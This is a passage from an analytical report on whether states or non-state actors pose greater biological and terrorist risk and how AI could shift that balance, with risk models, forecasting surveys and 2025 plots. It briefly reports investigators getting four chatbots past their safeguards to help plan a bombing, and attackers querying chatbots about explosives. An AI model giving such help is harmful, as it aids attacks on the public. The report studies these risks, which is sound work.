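These terms come from a scale used by British intelligence analysts, on which "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, "a realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, "likely" 55% to 75% and "highly likely" 80% to 90%. They describe how confident Kempkey and colleagues are that a factor will rise at all, so a "highly likely" increase could still be tiny. The judgements are also conditional on non-state groups getting access to sufficiently capable AI.

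One argument for the war-zone pathway is that 98% of deaths from terrorism occur in countries in conflict. Fighters there learn skills they couldn't get from manuals, such as how to adapt when the other side changes its defences. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, and cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to train with drones. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that the rise came before those reports and that the skills transferred so far have been human ones, with no sign yet of advanced AI.

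This pathway matters more for ordinary terrorism than for mass death, because it mainly improves the chances of attackers who don't have catastrophic aims. Experience flying drones does little to prepare a group to grow a virus. Groups that fight civil wars also usually want territory and supporters, so most of them are among the political groups with the least reason to want a pandemic.

Overall, Kempkey and colleagues judge it likely that more of these wars would increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, but they don't compare that harm with the danger from states. AI-assisted planning, the middle row of their table, is the only pathway they think likely to increase the number of people who attempt such terrorism.

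### What AI contributed to recent plots

*AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) collects several attacks and foiled plots in which someone used AI to prepare.

- On 1 January 2025 an American soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas, after asking ChatGPT about explosives. He shot himself just before the blast, which injured seven people.
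- On the same day an attacker inspired by Islamic State drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. He had scouted the area with smart glasses, according to Broekaert and Clarke, who study how terrorists adopt technology.
- In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. He had used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives.

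In late August 2026, Montreal police arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack, and they allege that he used AI to plan it. *"Tell me how to make a bomb"*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, notes that most details are still secret.

AI doesn't seem to have made much difference to the harm in any of these cases. The New Orleans attacker, who killed the most people, used a truck, and he could have filmed the street with an ordinary phone. The two bombers asked about information that has been available in books and on websites for decades. Kempkey and colleagues found little evidence that AI made the 2025 attacks more effective. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) found no public case in which generative AI gave terrorists an ability that would have been hard to get without it.

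Others see a larger change. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created 'New Era of Terrorism,' Study Reveals* (2025) reports three years of findings by the monitoring group MEMRI on jihadist organisations' experiments with AI. Many of the uses it lists are propaganda, such as posters, audio and recruitment videos, though some groups also explored attack planning. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", which fits these cases better than a "new era" does.

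The Palm Springs bomber's motive matters more than his use of AI. He believed it was wrong to create people without their consent, and said he wanted an end to human life. In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman had not yet seen any non-state actor explicitly adopt the idea of ending humanity to end suffering. Two years later, someone with a very similar belief carried out a bombing. Despite his aim and his access to an AI model, he attacked a single clinic with a car bomb.

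None of these attackers used a biological weapon. The plots also can't show what a skilled person could do with the models of late 2026, and collections of plots omit careful plotters who are never caught. Safeguards remain unreliable, at least for conventional attacks. Meyer (2026), in *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, reports a test in which federal investigators posing as ordinary users got four leading chatbots to help plan a bombing.

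### Whether AI will make more people try

AI could increase the number of attempts to cause mass death even if people's motives stay the same. Kempkey and colleagues compare AI with older sources of help. A manual can't answer questions, and a human expert who can might be an informer. An AI model can answer questions without the plotter having to confide in another person.

Kallenborn and Ackerman's main reassurance is that few ideologies can unite a team around mass murder. That would matter less if one person with an AI model could do work that used to take a team. RISE failed because its recruits talked, and a plotter with fewer recruits has fewer people who might talk. Nihilistic individuals, whom almost nothing deters, would gain the most. The need for physical work still limits the effect.

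The secrecy is also less complete than Kempkey and colleagues imply. AI companies can monitor conversations and block users, as Anthropic did with the scientists it suspected of misuse, and investigators recovered the Palm Springs bomber's chats. A person who asks a commercial chatbot for help with a weapon may be taking a bigger risk than someone who borrows a library book. A plotter can avoid this risk by downloading a model and running it on their own computer.

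Righetti assumes that an AI coach would double the share of capable graduates and laypeople who try to make a virus in a given year, but would not change the share of biology PhDs who try. This is reasonable, because the PhDs already know they could do it. But nobody has measured how many people give up on such plans because they seem too hard, so the doubling is a guess.

AI might also affect motives directly. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a hypothetical future in which more people want to destroy humanity, partly because some see it as flawed and want AI to replace it. There is no good evidence so far that AI has increased the number of people who want everyone dead, and a chatbot could just as well talk a desperate person out of violence as into it.

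If AI persuades unskilled people that they can make a biological weapon, many of them will fail, and some will poison themselves or get arrested. The average success rate could therefore fall even as the total danger rose. Failed attempts would also give the police a warning, as Aum's did, though the police missed it. Bleek thinks failed attempts can be a sign of better ones to come, so a rise in clumsy biological plots may be the earliest evidence that AI has led more people to try.

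## How intent and capability combine in risk models

The product that Kempkey and colleagues use for terrorism, attempt rate × success rate × severity, also works for comparing states with non-state actors. For each class of actor,

expected deaths a year = number of actors × intent × capability × severity

where severity means deaths per successful attack. Adding up the classes gives the total, and each class's part of the total is its share of the risk. Accidents need a separate calculation because nobody intends them.

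A huge number of people who almost never attempt an attack and nearly always fail could be about as dangerous as a handful of competent governments. To use invented figures, if 20 million people each had a 1 in 10 million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, and 1 attempt in 1,000 succeeded, together they would cause an average of 0.002 successful attacks a year, or one every 500 years. Five governments that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking in a given year and a 50% chance of success would cause 0.0025 a year, or one every 400 years.

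### Why averages can mislead

Multiplying a class's average intent by its average capability gives the right answer only if the two are unrelated. With I for intent and C for capability, the exact relation is

mean(I × C) = mean(I) × mean(C) + Cov(I, C)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the people who want mass death tend to be more capable than average, negative if they tend to be less capable, and zero if there is no such tendency.

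Suppose a million people include 10,000 experts, each of whom would have a 50% chance of succeeding if they tried, and nobody else has any chance. A hundred of the million will try. AI then gives everyone the same 50% chance as the experts.

| Who the 100 attackers are | Expected successes before AI | Expected successes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| None is an expert | 0 | 50 |
| One is an expert, as chance would predict | 0.5 | 50 |
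| All are experts | 50 | 50 |

Before AI, average intent is 0.01% and average capability is 0.5% in every row, so multiplying the averages always gives 0.5 expected successes. The true number could be anywhere from zero to 50, depending on how many of the attackers are experts. AI's effect also depends on this overlap, since AI creates all of the danger if none of the attackers are experts and adds nothing if all of them are.

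A negative link between intent and capability can protect people only to a limited extent, because expected successes can't fall below zero. At most, a negative covariance cancels the product of the averages, which here is half an attack. In the first row, AI adds 50 attacks, of which 0.5 come from losing the negative link and 49.5 from the rise in average capability.

### Whether the link has been protective

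In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated", which he thinks has helped to keep people safe. Someone able to release a plague is probably highly educated and disciplined, with a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner who wants to kill people usually lacks the skill. Amodei counts Ted Kaczynski and Bruce Ivins as exceptions who became famous because such people are so rare. He fears that AI will break this correlation by giving the loner the skill of a PhD virologist.

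Righetti assumes the opposite link in his model of lone actors. He gives people with PhDs in laboratory biology a 0.3 in a million chance per year of trying to make a virus for an attack, ten times the chance he gives science and engineering graduates. Biologists are more aware that the option exists, and a person who expects a 20% chance of success after three months has more reason to start than one who expects a 1% chance after a year.

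The limited evidence fits Righetti's assumption better. Ivins is one suspected attacker among roughly 150,000 such PhDs over 25 years, or about 0.3 per million a year. A database that Righetti cites lists 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom seem to have had science or engineering degrees. Among 20 million graduates, that is about 0.01 per million a year. But these samples are tiny, the database must have missed some attempts, and Ivins doesn't seem to have wanted mass death.

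Amodei and Righetti could both be right, because Amodei writes about the wish to kill and Righetti estimates attempts. Experts might be less likely than other people to want mass death but more likely to try a biological attack, since people rarely spend months on something they think is impossible. If so, AI that made more people capable would also lead more of them to try. The positive link between expertise and attempts would be reassuring only if experts were more dangerous for some reason that AI couldn't pass on, such as a grievance against an employer.

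Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also believe that defenders have benefited from a negative correlation between capability and motivation, but their main example is the restraint of the most capable states. AI could weaken this protection in two ways. It could make less inhibited people more capable, which is the Belfer team's concern and would raise the non-state share of the risk. It could also make capable governments less inhibited, for example by helping them develop a vaccine for their own people, which would raise the states' share.

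Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that people may not use the ability AI gives them. A biological attack could infect the attacker, doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people and can't easily target specific people. It might also take months of patient work, even with AI's help. He calls these obstacles "very flimsy protection" because motives can change and some terrorists are patient, as the 9/11 hijackers were. He would still bet against an attack happening as soon as many people are able to carry one out, but he worries that somebody will eventually try if millions of people have that ability for several years.

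Righetti's estimates suggest that impatience provides considerable protection for now. He assumes that about half of would-be attackers give up each time the effort required doubles, so that of those who put in a month, 32% would reach three months, 16% six months and 8% a year. Experts and superforecasters gave a science graduate a median 0.8% chance of building a virus after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. About 85% of the expected successes would therefore come from people willing to spend at least six months. An AI model that only made long projects more likely to succeed would not help most would-be attackers, who would give up too soon. To help them, it would have to make the work much faster.

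### A chain of steps

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson ask whether many weak actors or a few strong ones pose the greater biological risk. Nelson also co-wrote the TIME essay that criticises AI companies for fixating on lone actors.

In this model, an attack is a chain of N steps, and an actor has to pass all of them. The chance of passing a step rises with the actor's power (roughly, its skill and resources) along an S-shaped curve. Very weak actors nearly always fail, and a little more power hardly helps them. In the middle of the curve, a small increase makes a large difference. Near the top, actors almost always succeed and have little left to gain. Power follows a power law, so there are a great many weak actors and very few strong ones.

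A simplified version of the model has only two kinds of actor: 10,000 weak ones, each with a 0.3 chance of passing each of N steps, and 10 strong ones, each with a 0.9 chance. All have equal intent and try once. The expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.3^N for the weak actors and 10 × 0.9^N for the strong ones.

| Steps | Successes by weak actors | Successes by strong actors | Strong actors' share |
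|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 270 | 7.3 | 3% |
| 6 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 42% |
| 7 | 2.2 | 4.8 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 3.5 | 98% |

Weak actors are a thousand times as numerous as strong actors, but strong actors are three times as likely to pass each step. That advantage multiplies to a factor of 729 over six steps and 2,187 over seven, so strong actors account for most of the expected successes only when success requires at least seven steps.

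If strong actors are deterred, the chain must be longer before they lead. In this example, each tenfold drop in their likelihood of trying adds about two steps, moving the crossing point from seven steps to nine and then to eleven. A government's restraint can therefore put weak actors ahead if the chain is fairly short, but it makes much less difference to who leads if the chain is very long.

AI could also move the crossing point. If it raised weak actors' chance of passing each step from 0.3 to 0.5 and did nothing for strong ones, weak actors would lead for attacks of up to eleven steps. It could also remove steps, for example by replacing a specialist a group would otherwise need to recruit. Because the curve is S-shaped, a little help benefits actors of middling capability most, which is another reason to watch organised groups with some scientific training.

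In practice, the steps aren't equally hard, and Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest one mostly determines who can succeed. In the three-step chain above, weak actors are far ahead. If we add a fourth step that a weak actor passes once in 10,000 tries and a strong actor passes half the time, expected successes fall to 0.027 for weak actors and 3.6 for strong ones. Even if AI then made the other three steps certain for everybody, strong actors would lead by five to one. An AI model that gives excellent help with nine steps out of ten may therefore do little for a lone actor if the tenth is the one that stops most people.

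### Montague's reading of the chain

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023), Michael Montague, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins, says Sandberg and Nelson argued that disgruntled students and amateur biologists, though individually weak, make up most of the danger as a class. That summary fits only attacks that take few steps. Sandberg and Nelson's abstract concludes that if an event occurred, the perpetrator would probably be "highly powered", although weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the number of steps falls. Montague correctly reports their point that one very hard step could change who is most dangerous, and he believes such a step exists.

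His own argument is that an agent that could cause a global catastrophe has to spread by itself and be new to the people defending against it, and that its makers have to design, build and test it repeatedly. How well a new pathogen spreads depends mostly on the people and surroundings it meets, so nobody can predict it from the genome alone. The makers would have to test each version under realistic conditions, which he estimates is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. Small groups lack the resources for this. He doesn't think AI would change this, because the makers would still lack the necessary data about the world.

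Montague therefore rules out lone actors, and since states mostly avoid biological weapons, he considers ideologically motivated organisations like Aum Shinrikyo the most relevant threat. He thinks governments should spend less effort on controlling access to DNA and equipment and more on gathering intelligence about large secret programmes.

His point about testing is a good reason to doubt that a lone actor could make something worse than any natural disease, but he gives no measurements to support his enormous range for its difficulty. Aum is also an odd choice, because it failed to obtain a harmful strain of anthrax, which is far easier than years of secret development and testing. A state programme fits his description best of the actors compared here, and American intelligence agencies believe North Korea is still pursuing highly infectious or contagious agents.

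Montague also sets aside known pathogens, which he regards as less dangerous because doctors already understand them. The lone actors Righetti considers try to rebuild a known virus, and he counts anything that kills more than 10,000 people as an epidemic. The two could agree about almost every step and still disagree about lone actors, because Montague is considering much larger catastrophes.

### Righetti's model of lone actors

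Righetti's is the most detailed public attempt to put numbers into the product for one class of actor. He multiplies six quantities:

- the number of people who could afford the equipment
- the share who could build a virus in a working laboratory
- the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles outside it
- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a release causes an epidemic
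- the number of deaths if it does

In the body of his report, Righetti defines the third factor as a success rate, and he gives biology PhDs a higher figure (67%) than other people because he thinks they would cope better, so the risk calculation should multiply by it directly. But his summary tables confusingly describe it as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped", which would lead a careful reader to subtract it from 100% first. Doing so would leave the baseline risk almost unchanged, at about 0.17% a year, but would raise the figure with AI from about 1.1% to 2.7%.

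The table uses the success rates from the body of the report. Where AI changes an input, the second figure is for Righetti's scenario in which AI can coach people through both laboratory work and planning. The last row is the product of the other rows.

| | Biology PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
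| Could build a virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.05%, then 1% |
| Would overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Releases per 1,000 years | 5.9, then 11.7 | 1.6, then 34.3 | 0.3, then 10.4 |

Righetti gives each release a 20% chance of causing an epidemic. Multiplying the totals by 20% gives an annual chance of an epidemic of 0.15% without AI and 1.1% with it. His own results are similar, at 0.15% and about 1.0%, and come from a simulation that draws each input at random from a range.

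PhDs account for fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model but about three-quarters of the risk without AI. With AI, the risk they pose doubles, but their share falls to about a fifth and science graduates account for about three-fifths. The model therefore gives reason to worry about disaffected experts now, and about a much larger group if AI becomes good at coaching people through laboratory work. The concern about the larger group depends on the assumed rise from 1% to 11%, which the trial with novices did little to support.

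If the rates apply to everyone in each column, only two or three people in the world would make a serious attempt in a typical year, and about five with AI. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also predicts that most of the risk will come from non-state actors, but on the grounds that many people and groups would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. Righetti reaches a worrying result while assuming far fewer.

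Increases in intent and capability reinforce each other. If only the graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10%, Righetti's estimate stays below 10,000 expected deaths a year. If only the share of graduates who try rises, to one in a million, it stays below 33,000. With both changes, it exceeds 100,000. A company could therefore seriously underestimate the added risk if it measures how much its model helps people in the laboratory but assumes that the number of attempts will stay the same.

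Severity matters as much as the other factors. In another scenario, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1.0% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, because Righetti assumes that such an epidemic would kill 10 million people instead of 2.5 million.

### How uncertain the results are

Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic runs from 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and from 0.15% to about 13% with it. The ranges overlap, so a high estimate of the risk without AI could exceed a low estimate of the risk with it. The range for expected deaths with AI is 1,200 to 305,000 a year.

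The central figures for deaths are also medians, which are lower here than the averages normally used for expected deaths. A 0.15% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people comes to 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000, the median of his simulated results. Some simulations gave vastly more deaths, which would raise the average. If the results follow a lognormal distribution, as products of many uncertain factors usually do, the average would be about four times the median, or roughly 9,000 deaths a year without AI and more than 50,000 with it. A government deciding how much to spend on prevention should probably use the average.

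Six biosecurity experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and entered their own figures. Righetti had tried to find experts who disagreed with one another.

| | Righetti | Median of all reviewers | Median of the six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an epidemic a year, without AI | 0.15% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Chance of an epidemic a year, with AI | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year, without AI | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
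| Expected deaths a year, with AI | 14,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |

The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's figures, but this is weak confirmation because they had read a draft with his estimates and reasoning before giving their own. Compared with Righetti, they thought that lone actors were more dangerous without AI and that AI would add much less danger. In their median estimates, the number of people able to make a virus rises from 75,000 to 350,000, while in Righetti's it rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The reviewers also disagreed with each other so much that some of their 90% ranges didn't overlap.

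### How dangerous states would have to be

Righetti leaves states out, but his result can serve as a benchmark for them. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that seven states have biological weapons programmes and that an epidemic from one of them would kill as many people as an epidemic started by a lone actor. The two classes would then be equally dangerous if each programme's yearly chance of causing an epidemic, through an attack, an accident or a theft, were

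0.15% ÷ 7 ≈ 0.02% without AI

1.0% ÷ 7 ≈ 0.14% with AI

States account for more of the risk than lone actors if the annual chance of a catastrophe per state programme is above a certain threshold. That threshold is about 1 in 4,700 without AI and about 1 in 700 with it. This roughly sevenfold rise makes states less likely to account for the larger share, provided AI doesn't also make their programmes more dangerous.

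| Assumption | Break-even chance per programme, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's central estimates | 0.02% | 0.14% |
| The reviewers' medians | 0.014% | 0.09% |
| Low end of Righetti's range | 0.003% | 0.02% |
| High end of Righetti's range | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| Central estimates, with epidemics from state programmes ten times as deadly | 0.002% | 0.014% |

History gives only a very rough idea of the chance that a state programme will kill more than 10,000 people in a given year. Carus counted 23 certain or probable programmes. If they lasted 20 years on average, which is a guess, they ran for a combined 460 years. Japan's attacks on China may have killed more than 10,000 people, and no other programme is known to have done so. One event in 460 years is about 0.2% a year for each programme, which would put states ahead of lone actors both with and without AI.

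That calculation is weak evidence. It rests on only one event, so the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.005% to 1.2%, a range that includes both central break-even points. Some estimates of the Japanese death toll are below 10,000. Japan also had little to fear from China, so its record may be a poor guide to states that are at peace or face well-armed enemies. Still, a chance of 1 in 4,700 a year is very low for a secret programme that handles dangerous pathogens, and assuming anything lower would require great confidence in a government's restraint and safety.

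The benchmark also covers only lone actors. Organised groups like Aum would add to the non-state risk, but neither Righetti nor his reviewers estimated how much.

### Problems with multiplying probabilities

Engineers developed this kind of risk assessment for machines, and experts have long argued about whether it suits terrorism. Righetti cites several contributions to the debate, including Brown and Cox's 2011 paper *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. The main difficulty is that an attacker, unlike a machine, can learn which routes the authorities are guarding and choose another.

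How much a defence reduces successful attacks can depend on whether attackers switch methods. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of attackers use a method that succeeds 10% of the time and 40% use one that succeeds 8% of the time, so 9.2% of attacks succeed overall. If a government blocks the first method and everyone who would have used it gives up, successes fall by 65%. If they all switch to the second method, successes fall by only 13%. Attackers can also switch to something less deadly, as Aum did when it moved from biological weapons to sarin, so adaptation doesn't always make the outcome worse than the model predicts.

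In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security used a model to rank 28 biological agents by risk. The department evaluated each agent separately, although a terrorist choosing between agents would compare them. The National Academies' review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), pointed out that the model's numbers and rankings depended on assumptions at each of its many steps. A ranking of states and non-state actors has the same weakness, so a modest change to several inputs at once could reverse it.

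Intent is the input with the least evidence behind it. For lone actors, Righetti compared epidemic terrorism with two kinds of past attempts. Attempts to acquire unconventional weapons suggested a rate of about 0.01 per million people a year, and attempts to assassinate American presidents suggested about 0.1. Some forecasters gave figures as high as 100, which he thought were probably misunderstandings. Public records may also miss most attempts. They show about one ricin case every three years in the United States, but some specialists told him that more than ten people a year actually intended to use it. His figures for intent are a reasonable compromise between these sources, but relying on a different source could change the answer tenfold.

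The steps in a chain also depend on each other. Suppose half of a group of attackers have a 0.9 chance of passing each step and the other half have a 0.1 chance. Treating six steps as independent, each with the average chance of 0.5, gives a 1.6% chance of success. The group's actual success rate is 27%, about seventeen times higher, because the attackers who pass the first step are mostly the skilled ones, who will probably pass the rest. This is the same covariance problem that arises between motive and ability. Righetti partly allows for it by estimating how well people who had already succeeded in the laboratory would handle practical obstacles, and he raises the figure for novices as a result.

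Dependence can also work in the other direction. Aum avoided traceable suppliers, which helped keep its work secret but may have prevented it from producing a working agent. A group that recruits a specialist is more likely to finish the work but has one more person who might go to the police. A model that multiplies a high chance of staying secret by a high chance of technical success can therefore assume a combination that no real attacker has.

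Even so, multiplying intent by capability helps identify which assumptions matter. It shows, for example, that a tenfold change in the number of capable people makes little difference to the estimated risk if hardly any of them would try, and that better evidence about intent would be more useful than a more precise count of biology graduates. Judgements made without this calculation usually rest on the same guesses but leave them unstated.

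The method suits lone actors better than states. Across 220 million people, the yearly rate of attempts can be fairly stable even though nobody can predict who will try. Seven governments are too few to average over, and a war could make several of them more dangerous at once. A figure of 0.02% a year could be right as an average over a century but far too low in a year when leaders were considering an attack.

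## What forecasters and biosecurity experts estimate

Righetti's model leaves out states, so any numerical comparison between them and non-state actors has to rely on people's overall judgement. The most direct comparison is in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers asked, among other things, how many biological attacks states and non-state actors would each carry out by 2050. The 169 participants made forecasts, explained them in writing and argued about them in teams before giving final answers. Williams reports the median answers.

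| | Non-state attacks | State attacks |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 deaths, biology experts | 2 | 1.4 |
| At least 1,000 deaths, superforecasters | 1 | 1 |
| At least 100,000 deaths, biology experts | 0 | 0 |
| At least 100,000 deaths, superforecasters | 0.038 | 0.15 |

These are expected numbers of attacks, so they can be fractions. If attacks happen independently, 0.15 means about a 14% chance of at least one attack, and 0.038 means about a 4% chance.

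The experts expected 3.4 attacks with at least 1,000 deaths in about 28 years, or one every eight years, which is surprisingly high given that the twentieth century had only one. They expected non-state actors to carry out more of these attacks than states. The superforecasters expected states and non-state actors to carry out equal numbers of attacks of this size, but for attacks with at least 100,000 deaths, their median forecasts had states carrying out about four times as many.

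### How far to trust the four-to-one ratio

The ratio is rough because the median answers about states and non-state actors may come from different forecasters, so the pair may not match any one forecaster's opinion. The three forecasters below are invented, but their medians match the tournament's.

| | Non-state attacks | State attacks | Likelier attacker, in this person's view |
|---|---|---|---|
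| Forecaster A | 0.038 | 0.01 | Non-state |
| Forecaster B | 0.5 | 0.15 | Non-state |
| Forecaster C | 0.01 | 0.4 | State |
| Median | 0.038 | 0.15 | |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.19 | |

In this example, two of the three forecasters think non-state attacks are likelier, and the averages are almost equal, yet the median for states is four times the median for non-state actors. The real answers may look nothing like this, and checking would require calculating the ratio for each forecaster separately. Eleven of the tournament's 14 biology questions were also optional, so somewhat different people may have answered the questions about states and about non-state actors.

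The experts' medians of zero are even less informative. At least half of those who answered put zero, which taken literally means that an attack on this scale can't happen. Some of them probably gave the most likely number of attacks, which is a natural way to answer a question about a count, but that number is zero even for someone who sees a 30% chance of one attack. This makes the two medians useless for comparing states with non-state actors.

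There were also very few experts. The organisers classed 14 participants as experts on biological risk, eight of them graduate students. Only seven of the 14 completed the final survey on catastrophe and extinction, so the median is one person's answer, the fourth highest.

### Why the experts feared extinction so much more

The experts expected 0.5 laboratory escapes by 2050 that would kill at least 1,000 people, fairly close to the superforecasters' 0.68. But the experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 was 1%, a hundred times the superforecasters' 0.01%.

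Much of that gap comes from disagreement about what would happen after a catastrophe had begun. The organisers also asked how likely engineered pathogens were to kill at least a tenth of humanity. The experts said 3% and the superforecasters 0.8%, about a fourfold difference. The experts' figures imply that one in three such catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with one in 80 for the superforecasters, about a 27-fold difference. The two differences multiply to give the hundredfold gap. This breakdown is only approximate because these are also ratios of medians.

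The experts' forecast of zero attacks killing 100,000 people by 2050 is also hard to reconcile with their other answers. They gave a 10.25% chance that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period this century. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts the tournament's forecasts into yearly rates and finds that the experts' rate for engineered pathogens nearly doubles after 2030, rising by 0.17 percentage points. That puts the rate above 0.34% a year between 2030 and 2050, or more than 6% over the two decades.

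Laboratory escapes, which aren't attacks, might explain part of the difference, but the experts expected few that would kill even 1,000 people. Williams also suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. If they were instead thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen by itself, we can learn very little from their 1% estimate about which people are most dangerous.

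The tournament's organisers kept the questions about catastrophe and extinction out of the team debates because they worried that written arguments might give attackers ideas. As a result, there is no record of team debate on these questions to check. During the tournament, the superforecasters' estimate of extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold and the experts' rose slightly, so learning from each other did not bring the two groups closer on this question.

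### How many countries will have programmes

The tournament's experts predicted that people would believe 10.5 countries had active biological weapons programmes by 2050, and the superforecasters predicted seven. Both numbers are well above the four that American intelligence now focuses on.

Participants also predicted, for each of seven named countries, what share of an expert panel would agree that it had a programme at some time between 2022 and 2050. The superforecasters' median was 80% for both Russia and North Korea, while the experts' median was 95% for Russia and 92.5% for North Korea. Both groups gave the United States the lowest median of the seven, at 30% among superforecasters and 8.5% among experts.

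The forecasts allow a rough check on the earlier comparison between states and lone actors. A forecast of 0.15 attacks from seven programmes over 28 years works out to about 0.08% a year for each programme. Under Righetti's central estimates, seven state programmes would be as dangerous as lone actors if each had an annual risk of 0.02% without AI, or 0.14% with it. On these figures, states would be more dangerous than lone actors today, but less dangerous once AI could guide amateurs through laboratory work.

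This comparison probably understates the danger from states. The superforecasters' figure covers only deliberate attacks that kill at least 100,000 people, while the break-even points cover any epidemic that originates in a state programme and kills more than 10,000, including one that starts with an accident or a theft.

### A split that favours non-state actors

The proportions in the Effective Altruism Forum post, where most of the expected risk comes from non-state actors, are almost exactly the reverse of the superforecasters'.

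| Source of a biological catastrophe | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Non-state attackers | 80% | 65% to 95% |
| State weapons programmes | 15% | 5% to 25% |
| Accidents by well-meaning civilian scientists | 5% | 1% to 10% |

The post describes the split as highly uncertain and based largely on intuition. Accidental or unauthorised releases account for more than 80% of the state portion, so deliberate state attacks make up less than 3% of the total. For deliberate attacks alone, the non-state share is therefore more than 26 times the state share. The superforecasters' medians put states ahead by four to one, so the two estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

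The 80% estimate rests partly on the claim that bioterrorism has been rare and ineffective because it was too difficult, which fits what happened to Aum Shinrikyo. The post's other premise is that many people would want to cause a catastrophe. This is much less certain, because few trained scientists are suspected of trying. The estimate could be right even with very few would-be attackers, but only if those few became extremely capable.

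One author thinks states are about as likely to deliberately use a catastrophic pathogen as nuclear weapons, while accidents in weapons programmes have been common. The comparison with nuclear weapons is sensible, though pathogens and nuclear weapons could well be used together.

The author assigns civilian accidents a small share, reasoning that a pathogen would need several harmful traits at once to cause a disaster much worse than a natural pandemic, and that well-meaning scientists have no reason to combine them. The author's one exception is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Some well-meaning researchers had hoped to make them eventually, but recent warnings have made that much less likely.

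### What experts said before modern AI

Security experts saw terrorists as the main danger long before AI chatbots became a concern. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports the answers of 85 specialists in weapons and national security. Richard Lugar, then chair of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had sent the survey to 132 people whose opinions he respected. Of those who answered, 79% thought that any nuclear attack in the next ten years was more likely to come from terrorists than from a government.

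On biological weapons, Lugar asked only about the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities". The median estimate was 20% within ten years, and the average was 32.6%. Because he didn't ask about attacks by states, his survey gives no evidence that experts ranked terrorists above states for biological weapons.

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) revisited these forecasts in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* and found that none of the attacks had happened. This is only weak evidence against the biological forecast, since an event with a 20% chance should fail to happen four times out of five. Lugar's combined estimate, which put the risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack at as much as 70% over ten years, is harder to defend. If that risk had held for two consecutive decades, the chance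 of no attack would have been 9%. Syria's government did kill civilians with chemical weapons during this time, but the survey's chemical question also covered only attacks by terrorists.

Lugar warned that his survey wasn't a scientific poll, but according to Booker and colleagues, most later works that cite it ignore the warning. Their companion literature review, by Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024), quotes Carl Bialik's sharper criticism in the Wall Street Journal in 2005 that arms experts naturally tend to overstate risk because a bigger threat makes their expertise more valuable. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* names Lugar and the political scientist Graham Allison among those who predicted mass-casualty terrorism within five or ten years. Allison was also one of the survey's 85 respondents.

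Ten years later, Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, did ask experts to compare attackers. They surveyed 59 American experts from fields including biology, public health, defence and counterterrorism, using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. Boddie's slides for a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members, *Assessing the Biological Threat* (2015), report that the experts thought states significantly less likely than non-state actors to use a biological weapon, and an openly acknowledged state attack particularly unlikely. They rated religious extremists the most likely attackers, but not significantly more likely than other non-state attackers, such as disgruntled individuals and violent groups on the political left and right.

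This conflicts with the superforecasters' view less than it seems to. Boddie's experts ranked attackers by how likely they were to use a weapon, without weighting for how many people would die. Someone could agree with them and still believe that states account for most attacks that kill more than 100,000 people. The experts also disagreed widely about how likely a large attack was.

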